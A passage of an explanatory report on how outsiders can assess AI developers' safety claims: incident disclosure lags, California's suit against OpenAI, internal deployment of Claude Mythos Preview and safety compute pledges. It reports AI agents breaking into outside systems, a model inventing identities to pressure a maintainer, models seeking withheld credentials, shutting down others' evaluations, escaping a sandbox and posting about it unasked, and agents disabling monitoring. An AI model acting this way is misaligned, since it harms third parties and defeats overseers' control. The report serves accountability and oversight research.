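| May | Google's Gemini broke into three companies during tests | Irregular, as above | Google, 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal inquiry | 110 to 140 days |
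| 28 May and 9 June | Agents, possibly OpenAI's, tried to break into a Canadian government website | Transluce | Transluce, 28 September | 123 and 111 days |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | Not stated | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | 98 days |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI, which identified the agents as its own on 21 July | 8 days |
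| 18 July | An Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to Philadelphia police | Not stated | Anthropic, 9 October | 83 days |
| Summer | Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer during a test | Anthropic, in an internal review | Anthropic, 23 October | Unknown |

The median lag for the seven incidents with known dates is between 83 and 98 days. The Hugging Face attack is the main exception, and the only one the victim is known to have detected itself. OpenAI could hardly have kept the intrusion quiet for long once Hugging Face knew about it. When the victim had noticed nothing, the public usually had to wait for a company to finish a review or for a journalist to ask.

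Some of the dates are uncertain. Constantin places the tests run by Irregular in May, but Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) says Anthropic's tests date back to April. If the April date is right, the first breach was not public for at least 91 days. Tom's Guide says the Hugging Face attack began on 8 July, but the complaint's "roughly two-and-a-half days" fits a start on 11 July. The longer period may include steps that led up to the break-in. Constantin's article on Google appeared on 19 September, a day after Google confirmed the breaches, so an assessor who used the article's date as the disclosure date would be a day late.

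Attribution can also be uncertain. Transluce wrote that it did "not confidently attribute" the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of agents it had linked to the company before. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. The Canadian government saw no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. An assessor should keep this case out of OpenAI's total, or list it separately as possible.

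A long delay before disclosure can mean that a company failed to notice an incident or that it kept quiet about it. The tests run by Irregular help to distinguish the two, at least roughly. Irregular says it told the developers in late July, about two months or more after the breaches. Anthropic published its account within days, on 30 July. Meta confirmed its case in early August, after The Information reported it. Google confirmed its own on 18 September, at least seven weeks after Irregular's warning. If Irregular's account is accurate, all three companies were similarly slow to learn of the breaches, but Google was much slower to tell the public. Google may have needed time to investigate and contact the victims, though Anthropic also had victims to contact.

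The Medicare breach was an early test of OpenAI's new framework for disclosing incidents, in which the company said on 16 September that it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Reuters reports. The portal that OpenAI's agent entered held only aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had accessed no personal information. But the public learned of the breach from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, eight days after OpenAI's statement and 98 days after the breach itself. Albanese, who announced it after a phone call with OpenAI's Sam Altman, said the company had taken too long to reveal it. OpenAI may have been leaving the announcement to the government whose system its agent had entered.

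### Why recent months look quiet

The Associated Press orders its chronology by announcement date, and half of the entries fall in September. But all the September disclosures with an incident date concern events in May and June. Few publicly known incidents date from August or later. Companies may have improved their controls after the Hugging Face attack, but slow disclosure would produce the same gap even if they hadn't.

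An assessor can correct for this by estimating what share of incidents normally become public by a given age:

estimated total = known incidents ÷ share expected to be public by now

If half of all incidents become public within 90 days, ten known incidents from 90 days ago imply about twenty in total. Insurers similarly correct for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported to them yet.

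The next table uses invented figures to show how misleading the uncorrected counts can be. It assumes that 20 incidents happen in each period.

| Age of the incidents | Share public by that age | Known so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 80% | 16 | 20 |
| 90 days | 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 30 days | 10% | 2 | 20 |

The correction removes the false trend in the known cases, which fall from 16 to 2 and might suggest that the companies had greatly improved. But it is unreliable for the most recent period, where a third public case would raise the estimated total from 20 to 30. It is usually better to wait a few months before claiming that incidents are becoming rarer.

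The shares have to come from past cases, which make disclosure look faster than it is. By late October, the records can include a July incident only if it surfaced within about 115 days. A July incident that takes 200 days to surface is still missing, so the true median lag is probably longer than the three months calculated above.

Disclosure also speeds up when a company starts searching its old records. OpenAI did so in the autumn, and by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their sites or services, Tom's Guide reports. A burst of disclosures after such a review reflects the search and doesn't by itself show that incidents have become more frequent. Earlier estimates of the share of incidents that are disclosed also no longer apply.

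Some incidents never become public, and the formula misses them unless the share allows for them. If the 50% refers only to incidents that eventually become public, the estimate of twenty leaves out the rest. The real total would be thirty if a third of all incidents stayed secret for good, but nobody outside the companies knows the actual fraction.

There are some signs that many incidents have not been made public. OpenAI's 100 notifications and its 80 or more losses of control both far exceed the number of its incidents that reporters have described. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were going through tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. An assessor cannot add these figures together, because they count different things, or treat any of them as a total of serious incidents, because a notified organisation may have suffered no harm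 and many of the episodes may be trivial. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that the public list is nearly complete.

### California's lawsuit as evidence

A court file contains statements of very different strength. An allegation is one side's claim, an exhibit is a document or other item a party submits as evidence, and a finding is what a judge or jury decides after hearing both sides.

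The complaint that Bonta filed on 16 November 2026 consists of allegations made on "information and belief", which means his lawyers believe the facts to be true but do not claim to know them first hand. Some of the allegations are much better supported than others.

| Claim in the complaint | Standing when California sued | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI admits it | Already settled |
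| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times | Allegation, based on what the office says OpenAI told it | OpenAI's statement to the office, including what it counted |
| Agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems | Allegation | OpenAI's security logs and incident reports |
| OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies | Allegation | The policies, and test records from the same dates |
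| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | Allegation, which OpenAI denies | The subpoenas and OpenAI's full responses |
| OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance | Legal claim | A court ruling |

The claim that OpenAI broke its internal policies matters most to an assessor judging whether a company does what it says. In the introduction to the complaint, Bonta's lawyers do not name the policies or describe how OpenAI broke them. Until they produce a policy and a record of what staff did instead, an assessor can report that California has made the accusation, but should not lower OpenAI's score for practice by much. A prosecutor who has investigated a company probably has some basis for such a claim, but he is also trying to win a case.

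The dispute over the subpoenas shows how much control a company can keep over what it discloses, even when the law compels it to answer. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The communications described selected incidents only at a high level. Bonta's office also told the Los Angeles Times that it does not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions". If this is accurate, most of what the office received was close to a self-report, because OpenAI chose and edited the contents.

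*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri denied that the company had stonewalled. He said it had briefed the office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Both sides could be telling the truth, since OpenAI may have given several briefings but handed over few documents. A briefing does not let an investigator check what the speaker leaves out.

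The timing makes obstruction harder to judge. The California Attorney General's Office served an investigative subpoena around 30 September and sued about seven weeks later. Lawyers often take months to answer a large demand for documents, and they may begin with the least sensitive ones. A company is therefore fairly likely to have produced few documents after seven weeks, whether or not it has something to hide. However, OpenAI evidently had some count of its incidents, because it gave the office a number. It could probably have supplied a dated list quickly. If Bonta is right that it didn't, the missing list is more suspicious than the small number of documents.

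Such a list would also make OpenAI's claim about severity easier to assess. Myrow notes that California disagrees with the claim and points to the Medicare breach. That breach seems less serious than a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents, so OpenAI's description looks reasonable on this example. But OpenAI is comparing incidents it can see, and outsiders can see only a few of them.

The lawsuit may eventually produce much better evidence. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other, California can request specific records, question employees under oath, and ask a judge to step in if OpenAI refuses. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could lead to a fuller account of what happened. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, which makes it riskier for the company to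 delete anything.

The public may still see little of this. Myrow points out that court cases reveal information only if the parties do not settle before trial, and judges often let companies keep commercially sensitive documents under seal. The financial penalties alone may not push OpenAI to settle. International Business Times UK reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but OpenAI is probably more worried about the demands that it give up profits and change its testing.

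An assessor following the case should read OpenAI's formal answer, in which the company may admit some of the allegations. If there are exhibits, the most useful will probably be dated internal messages written before anyone expected a lawsuit. A judge's finding that OpenAI had misled the public would be strong evidence that it did, but the finding would concern testing in 2026 and might be out of date by the time it was issued. A win for OpenAI would not necessarily show that its testing was safe, because California might simply have failed to prove that a broad nuisance law covers this kind of harm.

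### Other lawsuits, inquiries and securities filings

Lawsuits about other subjects sometimes reveal facts that bear on safety. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In October 2025, his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, under oath. Sutskever testified that he had sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo before the board dismissed Altman in 2023. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and Sutskever said much of the supporting material had come from Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer.

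Sutskever's testimony is strong evidence that he wrote the memo and held those views, but weaker evidence that the accusations were true, since some of them came from a colleague. An oath gives witnesses a reason to be honest about what they know, but they may still know it only second-hand. The events were also two years old when he testified, and they concern the conduct of OpenAI's leadership, so they are little evidence of whether the company ran a particular safety test in 2026.

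The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has opened an industry-wide investigation into AI developers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* dates reports of the FTC's inquiry to the day before Bonta announced his subpoena. Myrow warns that such investigations can take years. The FTC generally keeps what companies submit confidential while it investigates, so the public has learned little from this inquiry beyond its existence. The inquiry shows that the agency was concerned, but it is not evidence that any particular company broke the law. It also doesn't independently support the California allegations, because both inquiries gained momentum from the same publicised attacks.

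Companies with publicly traded shares, such as Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, must report to investors in securities filings. False statements in these filings can expose a company and its executives to lawsuits and penalties, so a plain statement that something happened deserves considerable weight. The sections on risk are less informative because lawyers try to protect the company from later complaints by listing things that "could" happen. A warning that an AI model could cause harm reads much the same whether or not a model has already caused it.

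Silence in these filings is also weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Companies have to disclose what is material, roughly what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a breach during a test may be too small to matter to a company of Alphabet's size. American rules also require a listed company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but those rules concern harm to the company's own systems and data, so they might not cover a model that broke into someone else's systems. An assessor will usually learn more by comparing the risk sections from one year to the next, since a company that changes "could" to "has" is admitting that something happened.

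## Assessing internal deployment

Most of the incidents that became public in 2026 did so because a model had interacted with someone else's computers. A model that works only on its developer's systems leaves no such trace, and often has no launch date. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep retraining an internal model, connect it to new tools and split it into variants. Staff may come to rely on it without anyone deciding to "deploy" it.

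*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) predicts that developers will become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. Outsiders who test public products would then learn less and less about the models staff use. Internal versions can also be riskier than public ones. Researchers sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards, and an internal agent may be able to change the company's code or start a training run.

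An assessor needs to know which models a company uses internally and since when, how many people and automated agents use them, what the agents are allowed to do, how the company monitors them, and who approved the arrangement.

### What developers could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions for developers, in four categories. The questions cover any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment more narrowly, as use only within the company. The broader definition is more useful to assessors, because a released model can become much riskier once it has access to its developer's training code.

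| Category | What developers would disclose | Main cost to the developer | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are much stronger; scores on a few benchmarks; their share of internal computing | Reveals plans; may push competitors to speed up | Publish after a delay, or as rough figures; give the rest to regulators |
| Usage | The tasks; how long models run without human steering; how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews | Reveals how the company works; may look reckless | Publish a summary; give details to trusted outsiders |
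| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how staff tried to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Helps people or models evade the controls | Publish general methods; share specifics through secure channels |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; which behaviours staff watch for and how they respond; how the company reviews its rules | Exposes weak procedures | Allow confidential reviews |

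Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these drawbacks, but they concede that embarrassment is harder to manage. A confidential report keeps bad practices out of the press, but the regulator may still object to them. A company that expects to disclose whatever it finds may also decide not to look very hard for problems.

They would prioritise four questions: which worrying behaviours the company monitors for and how it would respond, how internal models differ in capability from public ones, what safety measures apply, and what proportion of changes to the training systems a human expert reviews. Only the last question requires a numerical answer, and a company could answer the other three in a few paragraphs too vague to disprove.

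Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments a company has and how long each has run, but ranked these questions lower. The second deserves more weight for an outside assessor, because a start date is short and easy to check against records, and without it nobody can tell whether testing came before or after use began. None of the 15 questions covers who approved a particular deployment, which an assessor would also want to know.

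Charnock and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Delaney and colleagues want one whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model, with an argument for why that is safe. They organise the argument by means, motive and opportunity. A model's means are its capabilities. Evidence of motive comes from past misbehaviour and from "honeypot" tests, which give the model an apparent chance to misbehave. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on how closely anyone is watching it. Harm requires all three, so a company can argue that a model is safe by showing that one is missing. The assessor must then work out which one the company says is missing, and how good the evidence for that is.

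### Reconstructing a timeline

An assessor checks whether a company tested a model before relying on it by putting four dates in order: first internal use, internal tests, external tests, and release. The release date is public. The others may appear in a system card, an outside evaluator's own report, a later research paper, or a leak. The assessor should note whether each date is exact or only a limit, such as "no later than March".

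A minimum estimate of how long a company used a model internally can be mistaken for the actual length. Delaney and colleagues write that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release and that the internal period has since shortened, giving GPT-5's three weeks of safety testing as an example. But as they explain in a footnote, three weeks is how long the evaluator METR had access to GPT-5 before release, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the internal period got shorter.

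### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it only to a small group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Its system card gives the date staff first got the model for general use, so outsiders can reconstruct this case better than most.

| Event | Date | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during training | Began before 24 February | No dates given with the description of the tests |
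| 24-hour alignment review | Shortly before 24 February | Length known, start time not given |
| An early version becomes available for internal use | 24 February | Exact |
| Serious incidents in internal use | Mostly with earlier versions, before 7 April | No individual dates given in the summary of incidents |
| Outside pilot users get early versions | Before 7 April | No date given with the description of the pilot |
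| Outside groups, including government bodies, test the model | Before 7 April | No dates given with the description of external testing |
| Announcement and limited release | 7 April | Exact |

The internal period lasted at least the 42 days from 24 February to 7 April, because a small testing group had the model during the 24-hour review and the developers must have been running earlier versions in training.

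The dates of the external tests are missing, but most of those in the system card probably took place after internal use had begun. Anthropic says that all evaluations in the card used the final version of the model unless it states otherwise. On 24 February staff had only an early version, and Anthropic adjusted the training several times afterwards. This is an inference that an evaluator's contract or access log could overturn.

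Anthropic held the model back from internal use while it ran tests. It had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. This time, a team from alignment, interpretability and security spent 24 hours running about a dozen kinds of test before the model could work as an agent on internal systems. The team replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation before lifting the block. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had similarly recommended that companies test for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, before internal use as well as before release.

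The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation, and the model shut down all users' similar evaluations despite warnings to be careful. Other early versions searched computer memory for credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. Anthropic admits it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed these versions.

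Rare behaviour is hard to catch in a day. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent sessions is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Anthropic's later monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01% per session, testers would have about a 10% chance of seeing an attempt in 1,000 sessions and about a 95% chance in 30,000. Clear attempts by the model to hide what it had done were rarer, at less than one in a million coding transcripts. At that rate, testers would have about a 3% chance of seeing one in 30,000 sessions. Testers can improve these odds by creating situations that tempt the model, but Anthropic concluded that its review had not put enough pressure on the model in long-running tasks.

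*What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), calls the review an important detail that others have overlooked. The review is also a good reason not to treat "tested before internal use" as a yes-or-no question, since Anthropic could truthfully have answered yes.

Anthropic's case for the safety of Mythos Preview rests mostly on motive, rather than means or opportunity. The company accepts that the model is very capable. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, explains that staff use the model across research, training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. The model cannot manage access controls, but it has the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic considered. Anthropic therefore argues that the model is unlikely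 to attempt them, and that monitoring would probably catch it if it did. The company puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The documents identify the model, the date and the kinds of work, and they describe the monitoring at length. But they say only that the model is "widely" used, which could mean by two hundred people or two thousand, and they attribute the approval to unnamed research leaders.

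The start date also helps to test the 30-day deadline in Anthropic's July 2026 policy for publishing an analysis of a significantly riskier internal model. If that deadline had applied in the spring, and Anthropic had determined on 24 February that Mythos Preview was such a model, the analysis would have been due by 26 March, 12 days before it appeared. This does not show a breach, because the policy in force at the time may have been worded differently and the date of the determination is not public. An assessor can ask Anthropic for that date.

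Outsiders could see almost none of this while it was happening. During one test, an early version of the model broke out of a restricted computer, as instructed, and then, without being asked, posted details of how it had done so on several obscure public websites. The posts were public evidence of an unreleased model, but a stranger who found them would have had little reason to connect them with Anthropic.

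### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment, meaning normal use by many teams. OpenAI answered "after" in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the institute's index. xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also took part in the winter survey, where one company answered "before" and another answered "partial". "Partial" meant that outsiders had finished testing for cyberattack skills, scheming and situational awareness (roughly, whether a model can detect that it is being tested) before broad use began. In the summer survey, when Meta took part and xAI did not, one company is on record as answering "before".

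OpenAI's answer is an admission, but a company that answers "before" needs to give a date to support it. Even if that answer is true, a few teams may have used the model for months before the assessment, because the question covers only broad deployment. The Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after.

In its survey, the Future of Life Institute also asked companies how much safety testing they require before broad internal use. The answers it received in winter ranged from no formal requirements to the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI replied that models at or approaching its "Critical" level would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it released them, and that it had no model at that level. By summer, OpenAI said that internal deployment already deserved attention at the lower "High"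 level for cybersecurity, because strong hacking skills could remove an obstacle to a model escaping or sabotaging research. It was still developing its tests and safeguards for this.

The change matters because OpenAI declared Astra "Critical" in September. Outsiders could then try to check its winter answer by finding out whether the extra safeguards applied to Astra while staff were still developing it, and from what date.

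OpenAI also told the Institute that a monitoring system covered "all standard internal coding agent deployments" and reviewed each agent's full conversation history, including its reasoning. In October it disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The two statements may concern different systems, and the word "standard" allows for exceptions. Still, a company's report that it monitors everything can be true without showing that the monitoring works.

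### Figures on AI-written code and AI-led research

Companies publish several self-reported figures on how much of their work AI does. They may want to impress investors with high numbers or reassure regulators with low ones, so an assessor cannot assume that the figures err in a known direction.

The most familiar measure of internal deployment is the share of code written by AI. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The second figure is probably lower because it counts only merged code, and programmers discard a lot of code before merging it. Staff are unlikely to have been using AI less. Both figures are good evidence that Anthropic uses its models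 heavily, but neither shows how important the code is or how carefully people check it. An assessor would learn more about risk from the share of changes that a human expert reviews, which Charnock and colleagues ask for.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is more useful to an assessor than a measure of who types the work, because it concerns who directs it. However, Anthropic defined what counts as leading and used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised the work Claude led. The rise is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but the exact figure depends on the definition and the raters. Outsiders could test the figure by rating a sample of the same projects themselves.

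Measures of speed are harder to interpret. Charnock and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that staff felt Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. Anthropic warns that doubling each person's productivity would make AI progress much less than twice as fast, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos Preview crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Anthropic's automated tests no longer helped, because recent models beat the best human scores on them. The company relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees and watched how they worked. It also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it.

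Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not do so this time. Its conclusion that the model fell short of the threshold may well be right, and it published examples of the model's clumsy mistakes as support, though it says it is less confident than it was for any earlier model. An outsider cannot check an officer's impressions, and 18 people are too few to support a firm conclusion, particularly when the outsider does not know how Anthropic chose them.

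OpenAI has published less precise descriptions of its internal use. Charnock and colleagues quote its statement that researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. This shows a privileged use but not its scale. OpenAI had also set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. That month it announced, in *Research acceleration*, that it had done so by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, so the announcement is good evidence that the company uses AI for research but weaker evidence of how well the AI performs.

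In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an internal deployment. The disclosure confirms that a model was in use inside the company and that someone was able and willing to stop it. To judge how well the controls worked, an assessor would need to know when the deployment began, when staff first saw a problem and who ordered the pause. The pause would be reassuring if it came within an hour of the first warning, but not if it came after several weeks of warnings.

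### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from it, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. They must send the state confidential summaries every three months, but Delaney and colleagues note that the laws also allow "another reasonable schedule".

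Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the rules as they stood in January 2026. The scope is unclear, the checks take place at fixed points while the models keep changing, and companies know far more than regulators do.

The scope is unclear in the two American laws mainly because neither defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company depends on the model. A company could describe months of heavy use as part of development. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

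The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. The act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not apply to using AI to develop commercial models, though nobody has tested the boundary. The act addresses the underlying models less directly. Under a recital, which helps to interpret the act, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Delaney and colleagues also think the European rules arguably cover internal use but are less clear than the American ones.

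The fixed checks suit products released in numbered versions. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal system in January, then retrains it daily and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to report. The American laws let the company define which changes require a new disclosure. The EU's Code of Practice ties updates to changes in capability, which fits internal models better. But signatories have to update a report only when they have reasonable grounds to believe their earlier safety argument no longer holds, so the decision is again largely theirs.

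Regulators also find it hard to know what to ask for. New York will have a register of large developers, but it won't list their internal models. Under the EU Code, companies submit a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. If a company uses a model only internally and the recital does not apply, Kwon and Casper expect European officials to see little more than a general description of the company's procedures. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. Officials would still need to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on unapproved deployment would cover only systems deployed outside the company that developed them.

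The summaries are secret, but under these laws the published frameworks must state what criteria trigger an update and how the company decides that it has substantially modified a model. An assessor can record whether a company defines "extensive" use, whether its criteria mention new tools and permissions as well as retraining, and whether it has ever announced an update under those criteria.

### Records and the case for secrecy

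Most of the uncertainty about internal use concerns facts that companies probably already have on file.

| Question | Records that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| When did staff start using the model? | The first entries in its access logs |
| How many people and agents use it? | Counts of accounts at each level of access; logs of agents' activity |
| What can the agents do? | The permissions on their accounts and the systems those accounts can reach |
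| Does the monitoring work? | The share of sessions it covers; alerts and response times; results of attempts to evade it |
| Who approved the deployment? | The dated decision, the test results available that day, and any written objections |
| Did outsiders test it first? | The date each evaluator got access, from the evaluator as well as the company |

Some of these records should stay confidential. A public description of exactly how a company monitors its agents could help a dishonest employee, and possibly a misbehaving model, avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report on insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators and limit the public summary to misbehaviour by AI.

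Commercial objections vary more. Details of how a company uses AI to train its next model could be valuable to a competitor. Publishing how much computing goes to internal models could do a different kind of harm by convincing competitors that they are falling behind and should automate their own research faster. But a company can stretch "commercially sensitive" to cover anything inconvenient. Anthropic marks where it removed text from the *Alignment Risk Update* to protect intellectual property. It has shown the full text to an internal review team and promised it to some outside reviewers, and it asks both groups whether the redactions are appropriate. The outside reviewers are the more useful check because employees share the company's interest in secrecy.

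Other industries let officials see sensitive material without publishing it. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and to drug companies, which submit detailed trial plans before testing. These arrangements depend on expert staff, secure facilities and legal powers that AI regulators mostly lack. Charnock and colleagues also propose that companies share details with independent evaluators such as METR, whose Frontier Risk Report drew on access to internal models at four developers.

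Companies have the least reason to keep secret the dates of an internal deployment, the rough number of users and the names of the people who approved it. Before a model is released, competitors might infer from the start date how quickly the company is progressing. After the release, they could do little with that date, and an attacker could do even less. Anthropic published the start date for Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, and other developers could do the same.

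## Estimating how compute is divided between safety and capabilities

The share of compute that goes to safety depends on what an assessor counts as safety work and what total they divide it by. It therefore has several right answers, unlike the start date of an internal deployment, which has one even if only the company knows it. Companies can publish very different shares without lying, and the differences may reflect their accounting more than their priorities.

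### What counts, and out of what total

Any definition of safety compute should include alignment research, and most people would also include tests for dangerous capabilities and misalignment. Safeguards are harder to classify because the compute they need can grow with sales, whether or not the company does any more research. For example, a filter that checks customers' messages for attempts to build weapons runs whenever someone uses the product.

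Some work makes a model both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind people prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists the method among current techniques for aligning AI. A company that counted all such training as safety work could report using a large share of its compute for safety while doing only what it would have done for commercial reasons.

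The total matters just as much. The table shows an invented developer that now uses 100,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, up from 10,000 two years ago. It uses half of the current total for research. Each row adds one kind of work to the row above.

| Work counted as safety | H100-equivalents | Share of all compute | Share of research compute | Share of compute held two years ago |
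|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Plus safety tests | 2,500 | 2.5% | 5% | 25% |
| Plus training that also improves products | 7,500 | 7.5% | 15% | 75% |
| Plus safeguards on customers' use | 10,000 | 10% | Not comparable | 100% |

The developer could defend figures from 1% to 100%. One cell has no figure because safeguards on customers' use run on the compute that serves customers, which is not part of research compute.

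An assessor also has to choose whether to measure compute in chip-hours or in calculations performed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than the final training runs that produce released models. Jobs fail, and chips sit idle while researchers fix errors. If safety experiments took 5% of research chip-hours but ran the chips at 10% of capacity, while other work ran them at 30%, safety would account for 1.7% of the calculations. Chip-hours are probably the fairer unit for judging priorities, because nobody else can use a chip reserved for a safety team, even when it is idle.

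### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. It worded the promise in two ways in the announcement. OpenAI first says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and later promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to "superintelligence alignment".

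Both versions of the promise count only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount promised did not grow with the company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Twenty per cent of the 2023 stock is about 20,600. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving the problem only 5.3% of its compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025.

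The figure of 20,600 is rough. Epoch AI based its estimates on OpenAI's disclosures of its computers' power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for a rounding error of up to 0.05 gigawatts either way, which alone would put 20% of the stock between about 15,000 and 26,000. OpenAI was also growing quickly, so it probably had fewer chips running in July than in December. But "secured" could include capacity OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received, which would make the promise larger.

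The schedule is even more ambiguous. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether OpenAI meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. The table applies these readings to Epoch AI's figure for 2023. An H100-equivalent year is the amount of computation one H100 chip does when it runs for a year.

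| Reading of the pledge | H100-equivalents in use in the third year | Share of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 | Total over four years, in H100-equivalent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20,600 | 1.2% | 82,400 |
| 5% in every year | 5,150 | 0.3% | 20,600 |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,030 | 0.06% | 20,600 |

In May 2024, Kahn spoke to about six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. All said the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more before the next one could request extra, called "flex" compute. According to the sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's flex requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

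This is fairly strong evidence that the team got far less than 20%. When Jan Leike resigned, he had said under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources all knew the same team and may have shared information, but they did not just repeat an agreed story. Five said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start.

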